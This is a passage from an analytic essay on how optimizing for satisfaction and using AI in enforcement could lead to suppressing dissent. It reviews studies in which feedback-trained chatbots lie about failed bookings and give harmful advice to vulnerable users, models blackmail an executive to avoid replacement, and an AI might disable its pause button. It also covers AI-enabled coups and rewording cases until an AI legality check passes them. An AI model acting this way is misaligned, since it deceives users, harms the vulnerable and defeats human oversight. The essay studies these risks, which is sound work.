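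The public could tell when a reply was empty. Where people rated the outcome, cases the government had dealt with scored 92 percent and those with an empty reply scored 31 percent. More people also took their complaints to higher levels of government after the app arrived. The scoring was hard on conscientious officials too. One receptionist helped settle a dispute over unpaid wages, but her superiors reprimanded her because one of the workers complained about her attitude. She concluded that it was safer to be "cold and neutral".

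### Chatbots trained on approval

AI companies also collect complaints, often through a thumbs-down button. A chatbot that learns to get fewer complaints may have become more helpful, or it may have learned to keep users from complaining without helping them more.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot to produce more of what got a thumbs-up and less of what got a thumbs-down, without telling it to deceive anyone.

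In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users who learned of the error tended to give bad ratings. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, for instance because of the weather in New York. Talking a user out of the trip is much like stopping a petitioner at the bus station, since both prevent a complaint without fixing the problem behind it.

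Another setting resembled therapy. At first, all the simulated users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to use drugs, steal or be violent, and it learned to do so. Real users would not all react this way, so the researchers made most of the simulated users prefer sound advice and only 2 percent reward such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize the 2 percent from their descriptions and gave harmful advice almost only to them.

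Suppose 980 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are pleased by sound advice and the other 20 by encouragement. The chatbot pleases the most users if it can tell the two groups apart and give each what it wants. An inspector who samples its conversations at random will find nothing wrong in 98 out of 100. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also found no difference between a chatbot of this kind and the original.

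The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it did improve the model's scores on the safety tests. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then talked more users out of booking, which is harder to catch.

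Training that rewarded only approval led the model to justify harmful advice, almost always by appealing to the user's well-being, when the researchers let it write out its reasoning before answering. It sometimes decided to manipulate people for their own good. This reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the answers, and a language model can imitate human excuses without having a motive.

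The users were simulated, and in the therapy setting the descriptions of vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible. Williams and colleagues report that the result holds without those hints. They found similar behavior in other models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can teach a model to single out vulnerable people, but it doesn't show how often commercial chatbots do so.

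OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. The update also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained that a new training signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

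Some testers felt before the release that the model was slightly off. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI launched it anyway because users had liked it in trials. The company had inferred from the ratings that people were happy. It learned otherwise from users' public complaints, whose count the model could not influence.

### Changing what people want

A system can also raise satisfaction by changing the person who is supposed to be satisfied. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an AI decides whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. Many recommendation systems add up a person's reactions as they occur:

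total score = Σ *R*(*a*ₜ, *θ*ₜ)

where *a*ₜ is what the system does at time *t*, *θ*ₜ is the person's state of mind at that time, and *R* is how that person then rates the action. Over *n* rounds, converting Bob scores −100 + 100(*n* − 1), or 100(*n* − 2). If leaving him alone scores zero, a system that plans three or more rounds ahead will convert him. Over ten rounds it gains 800 points, all of them from a Bob who is sincerely pleased.

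One could instead judge the system's actions by what Bob wanted at the start. The system would then leave him alone, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would go on feeding him conspiracies forever. Similarly, a planner that had fixed on majority opinion in 1850 would still be keeping women from voting. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, and find that each either permits influence people would object to or makes the AI so cautious that it can hardly do anything.

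The mathematics cannot determine which influence is wrong. If Bob were instead a boy who hates reading lessons and later loves books, the lessons would score −100 at first and +100 afterwards, just as the conspiracy theories did. But most people would call the lessons education and the conspiracy theories manipulation.

Asking for consent beforehand does not reliably separate acceptable changes to people's preferences from unacceptable ones. Children cannot give informed consent to being educated, and adults may agree to changes that turn out badly. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that pushed him toward poetry would be doing what he asked, but he would hate the life once he had it.

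Approval afterwards is no more reliable. In another of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than nagging, so it does that, and she ends up eating badly but feeling satisfied. Her approval is sincere, but the assistant produced it. A graduate's gratitude to a school has the same weakness, since the school helped form the graduate's judgment.

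A more promising test is how the change came about. A good teacher gives reasons that students can check, does not hide what the lesson is for, and lets them read authors who disagree. Joseph II's secret police, who were supposed to prepare the public for new decrees without being noticed, would fail this test, and so would Alice's assistant. But much ordinary upbringing would fail it too. Parents teach small children to share long before the children can follow an argument for it, and people pick up tastes from friends without noticing. It also matters whether the teacher gains from the change. A school that gets more money when its pupils report being happy has a reason to teach them to expect less.

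Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which changes are legitimate. Friends and teachers can do this partly because none of them influences everybody and the others can object. A planner that ran the schools, the news and everyone's personal assistant would not have that check.

An AI planner that had to raise satisfaction with housing could build larger apartments or spend ten years teaching people to like small ones. In preference falsification, people hide an objection they still hold and might reveal in a secret ballot. If the planner has removed the objection, people can vote freely and honestly for the small apartments without anyone having been silenced.

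## What AI changes: cheaper enforcement and models in governing roles

A planner that cannot persuade people to like small apartments can still stop them from complaining, but someone has to silence them. Joseph II paid informers and police directors, and Chinese counties sent retrievers to catch petitioners in Beijing. These people could refuse an order, carry it out slowly, take a bribe or warn a neighbor. AI may come to do much of their work. Researchers have also begun to put language models in simulated office to see how they govern.

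### Rulers and the people who carry out their orders

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because states cannot function without them. Workers pay the taxes, officials apply the laws, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. Relying on people for security restrains a government in two ways. If it badly harms the population its soldiers come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. A government that automates its army and police escapes both restraints, and better surveillance may let it break up protests before they have any effect.

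This could happen without a coup or a cruel ruler. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI because rival states do, and because it makes administration faster and cheaper. The result might look benevolent, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, while citizens lost their means of influencing any of it. A planner that evaluated itself by those outcomes would register the improvements but not the loss of influence.

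People who live under a harsh policy may depend on officials who take bribes or who challenge authority out of personal conviction, as some villagers in China did under the birth limits. AI officials would do neither. On this account, that is one of their attractions, but it also means they would have enforced the quotas of 1983 more thoroughly.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a narrower argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson discusses in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers and civil servants, and sufficiently capable AI could replace that help. The danger is greatest if developers train AI systems to be loyal to one leader, if someone secretly builds in such loyalty, or if only a small group controls the best systems. A coup is different from a government's drift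 into suppressing dissent, but a ruler already in office could use the same systems.

An example with invented figures illustrates the change. Suppose a crackdown succeeds only if 20 commanders all obey, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is about 12 percent. If AI reduces the number of commanders to four, that chance rises to about 66 percent. If copies of a single AI model replace all the commanders, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the crackdown depends on one decision instead of 20. If the chance of refusal is still 10 percent, the crackdown goes ahead 90 percent of the time.

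Crackdowns rarely need everyone to obey. At Novocherkassk, General Shaposhnikov refused to use his tanks against the marchers, but other troops shot them anyway. The possibility that enforcers will refuse orders, which AI would remove, has therefore often been a weak check on rulers. It may still have prevented many crackdowns that history doesn't record, because a ruler who fears his troops will refuse an order may never give it.

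AI could refuse to help with illegal repression more reliably than people do. If a model firmly declines, every copy declines, and a ruler cannot frighten it or promote it. But this protection depends on who controls the training, since a government that can retrain the model can remove the refusal. It also depends on the law, since rulers who suppress dissent often make the suppression legal first. Machines also need people to repair them and supply their power, and those people could go on strike. But there would be fewer of them, and data center technicians would not have to face the crowd.

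### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI already helps governments control protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news articles. The reports cover protests, political demands and threats, such as boycott threats. The paper matches them with nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and picks out the contracts with 7,837 firms that make facial recognition software. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, called for a system able to cover at least 30 million people.

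Police and other security agencies bought more of this technology after unrest. When a prefecture, a region usually centered on one city, had roughly 18 more reported events of unrest (one standard deviation), purchases there rose by roughly 0.7 contracts in the next quarter (about 0.2 standard deviations). The average was 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies were mostly reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

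It is harder to find out whether the technology worked. Agencies buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside local officials' control. They predicted when a prefecture was likely to have unrest from thunder, rain and poor visibility, together with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. Then they checked whether the prediction held equally well in prefectures that had already bought a lot of facial recognition.

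An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter, and more facial recognition combined with more cameras cut it by about half. If good weather would normally bring eight extra protests, it would bring six in a prefecture with more facial recognition and four in one that also had more cameras. Cameras without the software made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools, which makes it less likely that well-run or technically advanced local governments explain the result.

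The estimate is imprecise, and because prefectures did not receive their software at random, other differences between them may explain part of it. News reports also miss many protests, especially under censorship, though Beraja and colleagues somewhat ease this concern by finding similar patterns for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. They do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Neither researchers nor a planner could tell from these figures whether people stayed home because they were afraid or because they no longer had a complaint.

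The finding about staff is the most relevant to the argument over willing enforcers. Police departments hired significantly fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks, where few officers ever have to decide whether to hit someone, instead of patrolling.

The purchases also helped the suppliers. Firms that won a security contract after local unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years than they otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Suppression therefore improved the technology, which probably made later suppression cheaper and so more tempting, as in the water-supply example.

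*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, and that they turn to China for it especially after unrest at home. Their political institutions tended to deteriorate in the same period. The imported technology may have contributed to this, but a government that had already decided to crack down would also buy it. Established democracies use surveillance AI too. According to the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter*, Indian police drove vans with 360-degree cameras through mass youth protests over leaked exam papers and compared faces in the crowd with police databases. Activists have challenged this in court.

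### The cost of false alarms

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that AI can give a regime the control it wants. A system that estimates how dangerous each person is needs a threshold above which the police act. With a low threshold, the regime catches more of its opponents but also punishes more harmless people, who may turn against it. With a high threshold, it keeps more goodwill but misses real threats.

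The problem is severe because organizers are rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a city of ten million people has 1,000 organizers. A system that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will flag 900 organizers and about 100,000 other people. If a stricter threshold catches half the organizers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, the system still flags 20 other people for every organizer. More accurate software would improve these figures, but it would have to be extraordinarily accurate before most of the people the regime punished were organizers.

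This objection is strong if punishment means arrest, but weaker if a flag leads only to a lost promotion, a canceled train ticket or a post that nobody sees. The 100,000 people may never learn that the state has flagged them, so they have less to be angry about. Treating 100,000 people who had done nothing this way used to be too much work, but software can do it to all of them at once. Protesters will also have AI, which could help them organize, translate and check official claims. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies in which social media strengthened protest movements, so new technology does not always favor the government.

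### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026 an AI company refused a government demand, as a soldier might refuse an order. Anthropic let the US military use Claude on classified networks but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted permission for every lawful use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal. On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop the two exceptions, writing that the company could not "in good conscience accede" to the demand. He argued that the law gave too little protection, because agencies may buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

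The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that it said also excluded domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic sued in March. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures as likely retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

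The department had a serious argument that a company able to veto lawful operations has a power the public never gave it, since voters elect the government and not Anthropic. But soldiers who refuse to fire are also unelected, and people still value their refusal. A more practical weakness of a company's refusal is that the government can hire a competitor the same day, while an army cannot replace thousands of reluctant soldiers that quickly.

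If Judge Lin was right about the motive, the government's response was suppression in the broad sense, because it made open objection riskier. But it is not a good example of the drift, because the administration defended its position on grounds of national security and military authority, not general welfare.

### Systems that the next government inherits

A government that would never misuse AI may still build an AI system that its successor can misuse. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) describes how this could happen in an ordinary bureaucracy. Agencies that use language models must ensure the results are lawful, so they add automated checks that pass or flag each proposed action. The checks must apply some fixed standard to the many actions that are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal. A fixed standard helps courts and auditors notice when officials break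 the rules, but it also lets officials learn exactly which questionable actions will pass.

Suppose a new executive wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents. In a traditional agency, he has to persuade many officers to read the rules selectively, and any of them might refuse or call a journalist. In an agency that relies on a language model to review cases, his staff can reword and resubmit a case against a critic until the model stops flagging it. Peterson shows in a formal model that once the checks deter blatant abuses, standardizing them further can increase the danger, because insiders can study the system more easily.

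Peterson does not want governments to give up standard procedures, which also protect people from arbitrary officials. The log of rejected drafts might be the best evidence a critic could bring to court, if the critic could see it. In the model, the successor wants to weaken democracy, but an impatient reformer who thought his critics were causing deaths could use the same method.

### A parliament of language models

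In the cases so far, AI systems have worked for human rulers. *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) instead simulates a country where language models hold office. It has 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media outlet and a mediator. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, plays the legislators, citizens and media outlet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, plays the mediator.

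Each character has a traumatic past, a hidden agenda and a greatest fear, such as "Becoming the authoritarian I swore to prevent". The characters debate, vote and pass laws over ten sessions. In the fourth session, the budget falls short by 40 percent. In the ninth, water runs low and a rumor spreads that a council member is diverting supplies to political allies.

The design allows two voting systems, two constitutions and two kinds of debate. The weak constitution has a few poorly enforced rules. The strong one adds principles to the instructions given to the legislators and the executive, telling them to include minorities, state the trade-offs of their decisions and put public welfare first. Free debates have no moderator, while in mediated debates GPT-4o looks for common ground and proposes compromises.

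To measure abuse of power, Srinivasan and Patapati wrote a program that scans speeches, bills and media reports for eight kinds of self-serving language, such as proposals to silence the opposition, bypass the legislature or suspend civil liberties. The program weights each by severity, and they call the total the Power-Preservation Index, on which lower values are better.

| | Weak constitution, free debate | Strong constitution, free debate | Strong constitution, mediated debate |
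|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Change in citizens' welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Polarization | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Under the weak constitution, debate turned into threats and blackmail. One legislator threatened to gut her colleagues' local projects if they voted against her bill. The strong constitution halved the index, and mediation halved it again. In the budget crisis, the mediator proposed a wealth tax with independent audits and an end date, which gave each party something it wanted.

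These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The index counts words, and the strong constitution specifies which values the agents should express, so they may only have learned to talk more politely. A prime minister who quietly hid complaints and made gracious speeches would score close to zero. Some characters also have backstories in which they believe that power is all that matters, so bad behavior under the weak constitution may reflect DeepSeek-R1 playing its assigned roles well more than any tendency of its own.

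The published results cover only three of the eight possible combinations of institutions. In all three, the candidate with the most votes wins, so we can't tell whether proportional representation would have helped. The results also omit mediation under the weak constitution, which would have shown how much the mediator achieved alone. Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that they ran each combination only a few times.

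The experiment's greatest limitation here is that it did not deliberately make welfare conflict with respect for opponents, which a test of the drift would have to do. The strong constitution required both, and both improved.

### Elected and appointed leaders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compares leaders whom a group could replace with leaders it could not. Eight agents share a natural resource, such as fish in a lake, for six rounds. Each agent privately decides how much to take, and what remains then doubles on average, up to a maximum of 100 units. If the lake is full, each agent can take 6.25 units and the lake will be full again next round. The game ends if fewer than five units remain.

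Some groups had no leader. Others had one permanent leader, instructed to be anything from altruistic to ruthlessly competitive. In the remaining groups, four candidates with different characters proposed policies each round and the other agents voted. Separate runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were all about a year old or older when the study appeared.

Across all runs, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 percent more than groups without leaders and lasted more than twice as long. They also caught 16.7 percent more than groups with permanent leaders. But that last comparison averages good permanent leaders with terrible ones. With GPT-4o and instructions to be truthful, the figures were as follows:

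| Leadership | Total catch | Rounds survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, cares about the group | 221 | 5.8 |
| Elected (average) | 179 | 4.5 |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |
| None | 118 | 1.9 |

The best result in this setting therefore came from a benevolent ruler whom nobody could remove. The same kind of leader also beat the elected average when the instructions permitted deception and in a larger group of 20 agents. It also shared the catch more equally. Supporters of a handover to AI could fairly cite these results as evidence for their view.

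However, they would have to know in advance which leader they were getting. Suppose a group must choose between elections and a permanent leader who will turn out to be either the caring one or the competitive one. Based on the GPT-4o figures, the group should accept the permanent leader only if it is at least 65 percent sure the leader will be the caring one. In the larger group, which used GPT-4.1, the threshold is 83 percent. Faulkner and colleagues make the general point that elections protect a group from getting stuck with a bad leader.

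The leaders had little power to abuse. They could propose a policy, but they could not punish anyone who ignored it, stop anyone from speaking or cancel an election. Their one advantage was that only they saw how much each agent had really taken, and they could misreport the figures to hide that they had taken too much. Rival candidates could expose a leader who did this in the next round, once they had seen the earlier statistics. This is a simple form of the protection that Popper wanted critics to provide, and it worked only because the rules gave the rivals the statistics and a platform.

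### Closer to a test of the drift

A model that serves as an enforcer would have to decide when to disobey. Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, built agents that break traffic rules only for a good reason, such as escaping a fire, and only if no lawful alternative would do. The agents are also designed to obey a traffic officer even when they have a strong case for breaking the rule, and the researchers count this obedience as a success. This makes sense at a busy intersection, but a riot-control system built on the same principle would obey an officer even when it had excellent grounds to refuse.

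Earlier experiments that Yehia and colleagues review suggest that language models can easily play an obedient or abusive official. When researchers had versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 simulate participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, the simulated participants followed orders to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. Models cast as prison guards used dehumanizing language although nobody had told them to do harm. In a set of 134 text adventures, agents deceived people and sought power when this raised their score. These models are old, and they may have been imitating famous human experiments described in their training data. The text adventures are more informative because the agents had a score to maximize, as a planner does.

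Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) comes closer to a planner dealing with an opponent. A model handling a fictional company's email was instructed to pursue a goal that conflicted with the company's new plans. It learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The researchers had left few other ways to protect the goal, so the figures do not predict how often models would do this in practice. Some models also resorted to blackmail without such a conflict. Like Struensee when he tightened the press rules, the models may have been trying to keep their position as much as to advance their goals.

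Questionnaires offer weaker evidence. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2025), by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, found that language models generally prefer democratic values and leaders, but view authoritarian leaders more favorably when the questions are in Mandarin. The models also often named authoritarian figures as role models. Joseph II would have given liberal answers to such a questionnaire in 1781, so a model's opinions may be a poor guide to what it would do once critics were blocking its plans.

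A more direct experiment would put a model in charge of a policy that it had good reason to think would save lives, let simulated citizens protest the policy, and give the model an easy, quiet way to stop them. Researchers could raise the model's confidence in the policy without making the citizens less likely to be right. If the model reasons like the planner in the water example, it will silence the citizens more often as its confidence rises.

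## Design features that keep objection effective

A designer could try to keep the water-supply planner from banning its opponents' meetings by including the freedom to object in its welfare objective, or by removing the ban from its options.

### Constraints and weights

A planner that treats freedom as one value among others chooses the policy *p* with the highest

*W*(*p*) + *vF*(*p*)

where *F*(*p*) measures how free people remain to object, and *v* is the value the designer puts on each unit of that freedom. Whatever finite number the designer picks for *v*, a large enough gain in *W* outweighs it, as in the water example. A constrained planner maximizes *W*(*p*) alone but considers only policies that suppress nobody. This has a price. At 95 percent confidence, the water planner would give up 10.5 units of expected welfare, and it would have to give up 10,000 just the same.

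The philosopher Robert Nozick drew this distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought of rights as "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal and are not part of the goal. He contrasted them with a "utilitarianism of rights", which tries to minimize the total number of violations. If an official could calm a murderous mob by punishing someone he knows to be innocent, minimizing violations would favor the punishment even though a side constraint would forbid it.

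A planner that tried to minimize violations of free speech could end up censoring people. Suppose a party with one newspaper has a 20 percent chance of taking power and would then close ten other papers. The planner expects two closures if it does nothing, so it closes the party's newspaper today.

Amartya Sen replied in "Rights and Agency" (1982) that rights can be goals as well as limits. In his example, a gang plans to beat up a shopkeeper called Ali. Ali's friend Donna can warn him only if she breaks into Charles's office to find out where the attack will happen. If Charles's right to privacy is a strict side constraint, Donna may not break in, so she can't warn Ali. Sen concluded that a moral theory should count rights violations among the bad outcomes that people have reason to prevent, while still giving weight to who commits them.

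Sen is right that Donna may break into Charles's office, but she does it once, in an emergency, and can answer for it to Charles and a court. A planner would make such judgments thousands of times, using its own forecasts, and might also control the court. Even Nozick left open whether a constraint may be overridden to prevent a catastrophe. That exception is dangerous when a planner expects enormous benefits from its policies, because the planner can then describe almost any delay as a catastrophe.

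Constraints also fail in ways that weights do not. A planner forbidden to arrest critics can still bury their complaints on the tenth page of results, unless the designer defined that as suppression. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's "Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty" (2006) raises a subtler problem about acts that might break a rule. A planner that may take no risk of suppressing a critic cannot run a spam filter. Suppose it may instead delete a post whenever the chance that the post is honest criticism is below 5 percent. If it deletes 100 posts, each with an independent 4 percent chance, there is a 98 percent chance that it has deleted at least one honest criticism, although it obeyed the rule every time. A designer can set the limit for the whole filter instead of each post, but then has to decide how many wrongly deleted criticisms are acceptable, which brings back the weighing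 that the constraint was meant to avoid.

### Objections that tell the planner nothing new

A constraint that protects objection needs a reason. The usual reason, that critics find mistakes, does not help the farmer whose land a reservoir would flood, because the planner has already counted the farmer's losses and his objection would reveal no mistake.

Immanuel Kant gave another reason in a 1793 essay on the saying that something may be true in theory but useless in practice. He described a "paternal government", which treats its subjects as children who cannot tell what is good for them and must wait for the ruler to decide how they ought to be happy. Kant called this the greatest despotism imaginable, even under a kind ruler. The wrong is treating adults as unfit to run their own lives, so a ruler cannot correct it by learning more about what makes them happy.

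Kant also called "freedom of the pen" the only safeguard of the people's rights. But he denied that subjects may ever resist their ruler by force, so a ruler could ignore their objections indefinitely. In 1794 the king of Prussia reprimanded him for writing about religion, and Kant promised to stop.

John Stuart Mill's argument in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859) is largely about information. The opinion a government silences may be true or partly true. Even a false one is useful, because people who never have to defend a true belief forget the reasons for it. Mill also thought we are entitled to act on an opinion only if everyone is free to refute it. A planner that bans the meetings therefore undermines its own claim to be 95 percent sure.

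This is the best short answer to the confident planner, but Mill made an exception that a superintelligent planner might apply to everyone. He based liberty on utility in a broad sense. After a career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India, he accepted despotism over peoples he called barbarians, provided it improved them, because he believed they could not yet learn from free discussion.

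In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask what gives an AI the right to decide at all. They argue that because reasonable people disagree about values, nobody can justify an AI's rules by proving them correct, but giving everyone affected a say might justify the rules politically instead. They think the most promising reason to do this is that it could prevent illegitimate coercion, though they list several steps that nobody has yet established, including whether an AI's alignment can coerce its users at all. An AI that moved farmers off their land would clearly be coercing them. But the argument depends on uncertainty about values, so a planner that believed it had found the moral truth would think the argument no longer applied, though Kant's objection would still stand.

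Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, separates whether a system pursues the right objectives safely (alignment) from whether the people under its power believe it exercises that power rightfully (legitimacy, in the sociological sense). Even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, as social media companies did. They gave far more people a way to speak, yet the public came to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules.

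This definition is flawed because a planner that ran the news could shape people's beliefs, and so make its rule count as legitimate, without giving anyone a say. Abiri's practical proposals are stronger. They include having an institution people already recognize visibly write the rules, and giving people a right to an impartial review of decisions.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to promote human flourishing but warn that a system becomes paternalistic when it treats well-being as a single objective to maximize. They want people and communities to choose their own goals, with many separate centers of oversight.

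The farmer's objection is a demand for a reason he can examine, compensation, or a ruling from a court that could still stop the reservoir. If the planner counts only the comfort he gets from being heard, it can provide that comfort with a sympathetic chatbot and give him none of the things he asked for.

### An objective built on human power

A designer could replace the welfare objective rather than add a constraint to it. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an AI that tries to increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have, without knowing or guessing what those goals are. This blocks an early step in the slide toward suppressing dissent, because an AI with no view about how people should live has less reason to treat their disagreement as an error.

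For each person *h*, the AI first calculates

*X*ₕ = Σ *V*ₕ(*g*)^*ζ*

where *V*ₕ(*g*) is the chance that the person would reach goal *g* by trying, given what they know and how others behave. The sum runs over every goal the person might have. Someone who can pick either of two sure outcomes has an *X* of 2. Heitzig and Potham set *ζ* to 2 in their experiment, which favors reliable options: a person who can only choose between two coin tosses has an *X* of 1. The AI then combines everyone's power into one score,

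*U* = −(Σ *X*ₕ^−*ξ*)^*η*

With *ξ* set to 1, the expression inside the brackets is the sum of 1/*X* over all people. The smaller this sum, the better the score, so an extra option improves the score much more when it goes to someone who has few. The exponent *η*, slightly above 1, discourages the AI from sacrificing people's power today for more power later. The AI adds up the scores over time and usually, though not always, takes the action with the best total. Heitzig and Potham allow these exceptions deliberately, in case their measure of power leaves something out.

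In a test of the idea, a locked door separated a person from part of a tiny simulated world. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go.

The formula gives special protection to a person's last choice. Cutting someone from two options to one raises the sum by a half, and giving more options to one other person who already has at least two lowers it by less than that, however many they get. The AI therefore would not take away a poor person's last choice to give a powerful person more options.

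The protection fails, though, when an unpopular minority faces a majority. If three other people go from two options to four, the sum falls by three quarters, which more than offsets the effect of one person losing out. If the others already have ten options each, one extra option for 56 of them is enough. A thousand people could therefore lose their last choice so that a town of 56,000 could have one more option each. Raising *ξ* to 5 increases the number of beneficiaries needed per victim from 56 to about 256,000, which is a great improvement, but a large country could still have that many beneficiaries.

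The formula also gives political influence very little weight. Suppose a critic has a 1 percent chance of stopping the reservoir. With *ζ* at 2, that chance adds 0.01², or one ten-thousandth of what a sure option adds. Most people's influence on government is a small chance of changing something large, so the AI could take away their right to campaign, give each of them a reliable bus service, and record an increase in human power.

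Heitzig and Potham acknowledge other troubling cases. An AI that thinks it is very helpful might disable its own pause button, since people would have less power while the AI was paused. It might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if this helped them coordinate. A government that hid how many citizens opposed it could offer the same excuse. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for this kind of deception, but they are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they raise total power. They call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

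### Rules written by AI companies

The companies that build the leading models have tried a mixture of constraints and judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which Anthropic released in January, relies mostly on judgment but also lists a few hard constraints that Claude must keep however good the argument for breaking them. One forbids helping anyone to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. The hard constraints work as Nozick's do, limiting Claude's own actions without giving it a duty to prevent what others do. They also cannot conflict with one another, because Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing.

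Lesser abuses of power are a matter for judgment. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, highlights a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether people gained the power through a fair process, whether others can still contest or undo it, and whether its holders act openly.

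Joseph II's secret influence on public opinion would fail the last of these tests. A lawful order to leave protest meetings off a city's events page is harder to classify. It is far from a seizure of absolute control, and a model that weighs it against clean water for a million people might well comply. Claude therefore has to use judgment about the mildest forms of suppression.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, set red lines against using its models for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation, or eroding participation in civic processes (OpenAI, 2025). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared that text with the version of October 29, 2026, and found these principles unchanged. The red line on civic participation comes closer to covering the events page, but someone still has to decide when one missing notice erodes participation.

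OpenAI also tries to keep its models from having a welfare objective of their own. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that models should not pursue it autonomously. The October 2026 version, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". A model may point out consequences people have overlooked, but they should still make the decision.

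This is a sensible precaution against a model that starts drifting toward suppressing dissent on its own, but it protects less against a government that uses the model. A minister with a sincere plan for the general good can supply the welfare objective, and a model faithful to human intent would help carry out the plan until a request crossed a red line.

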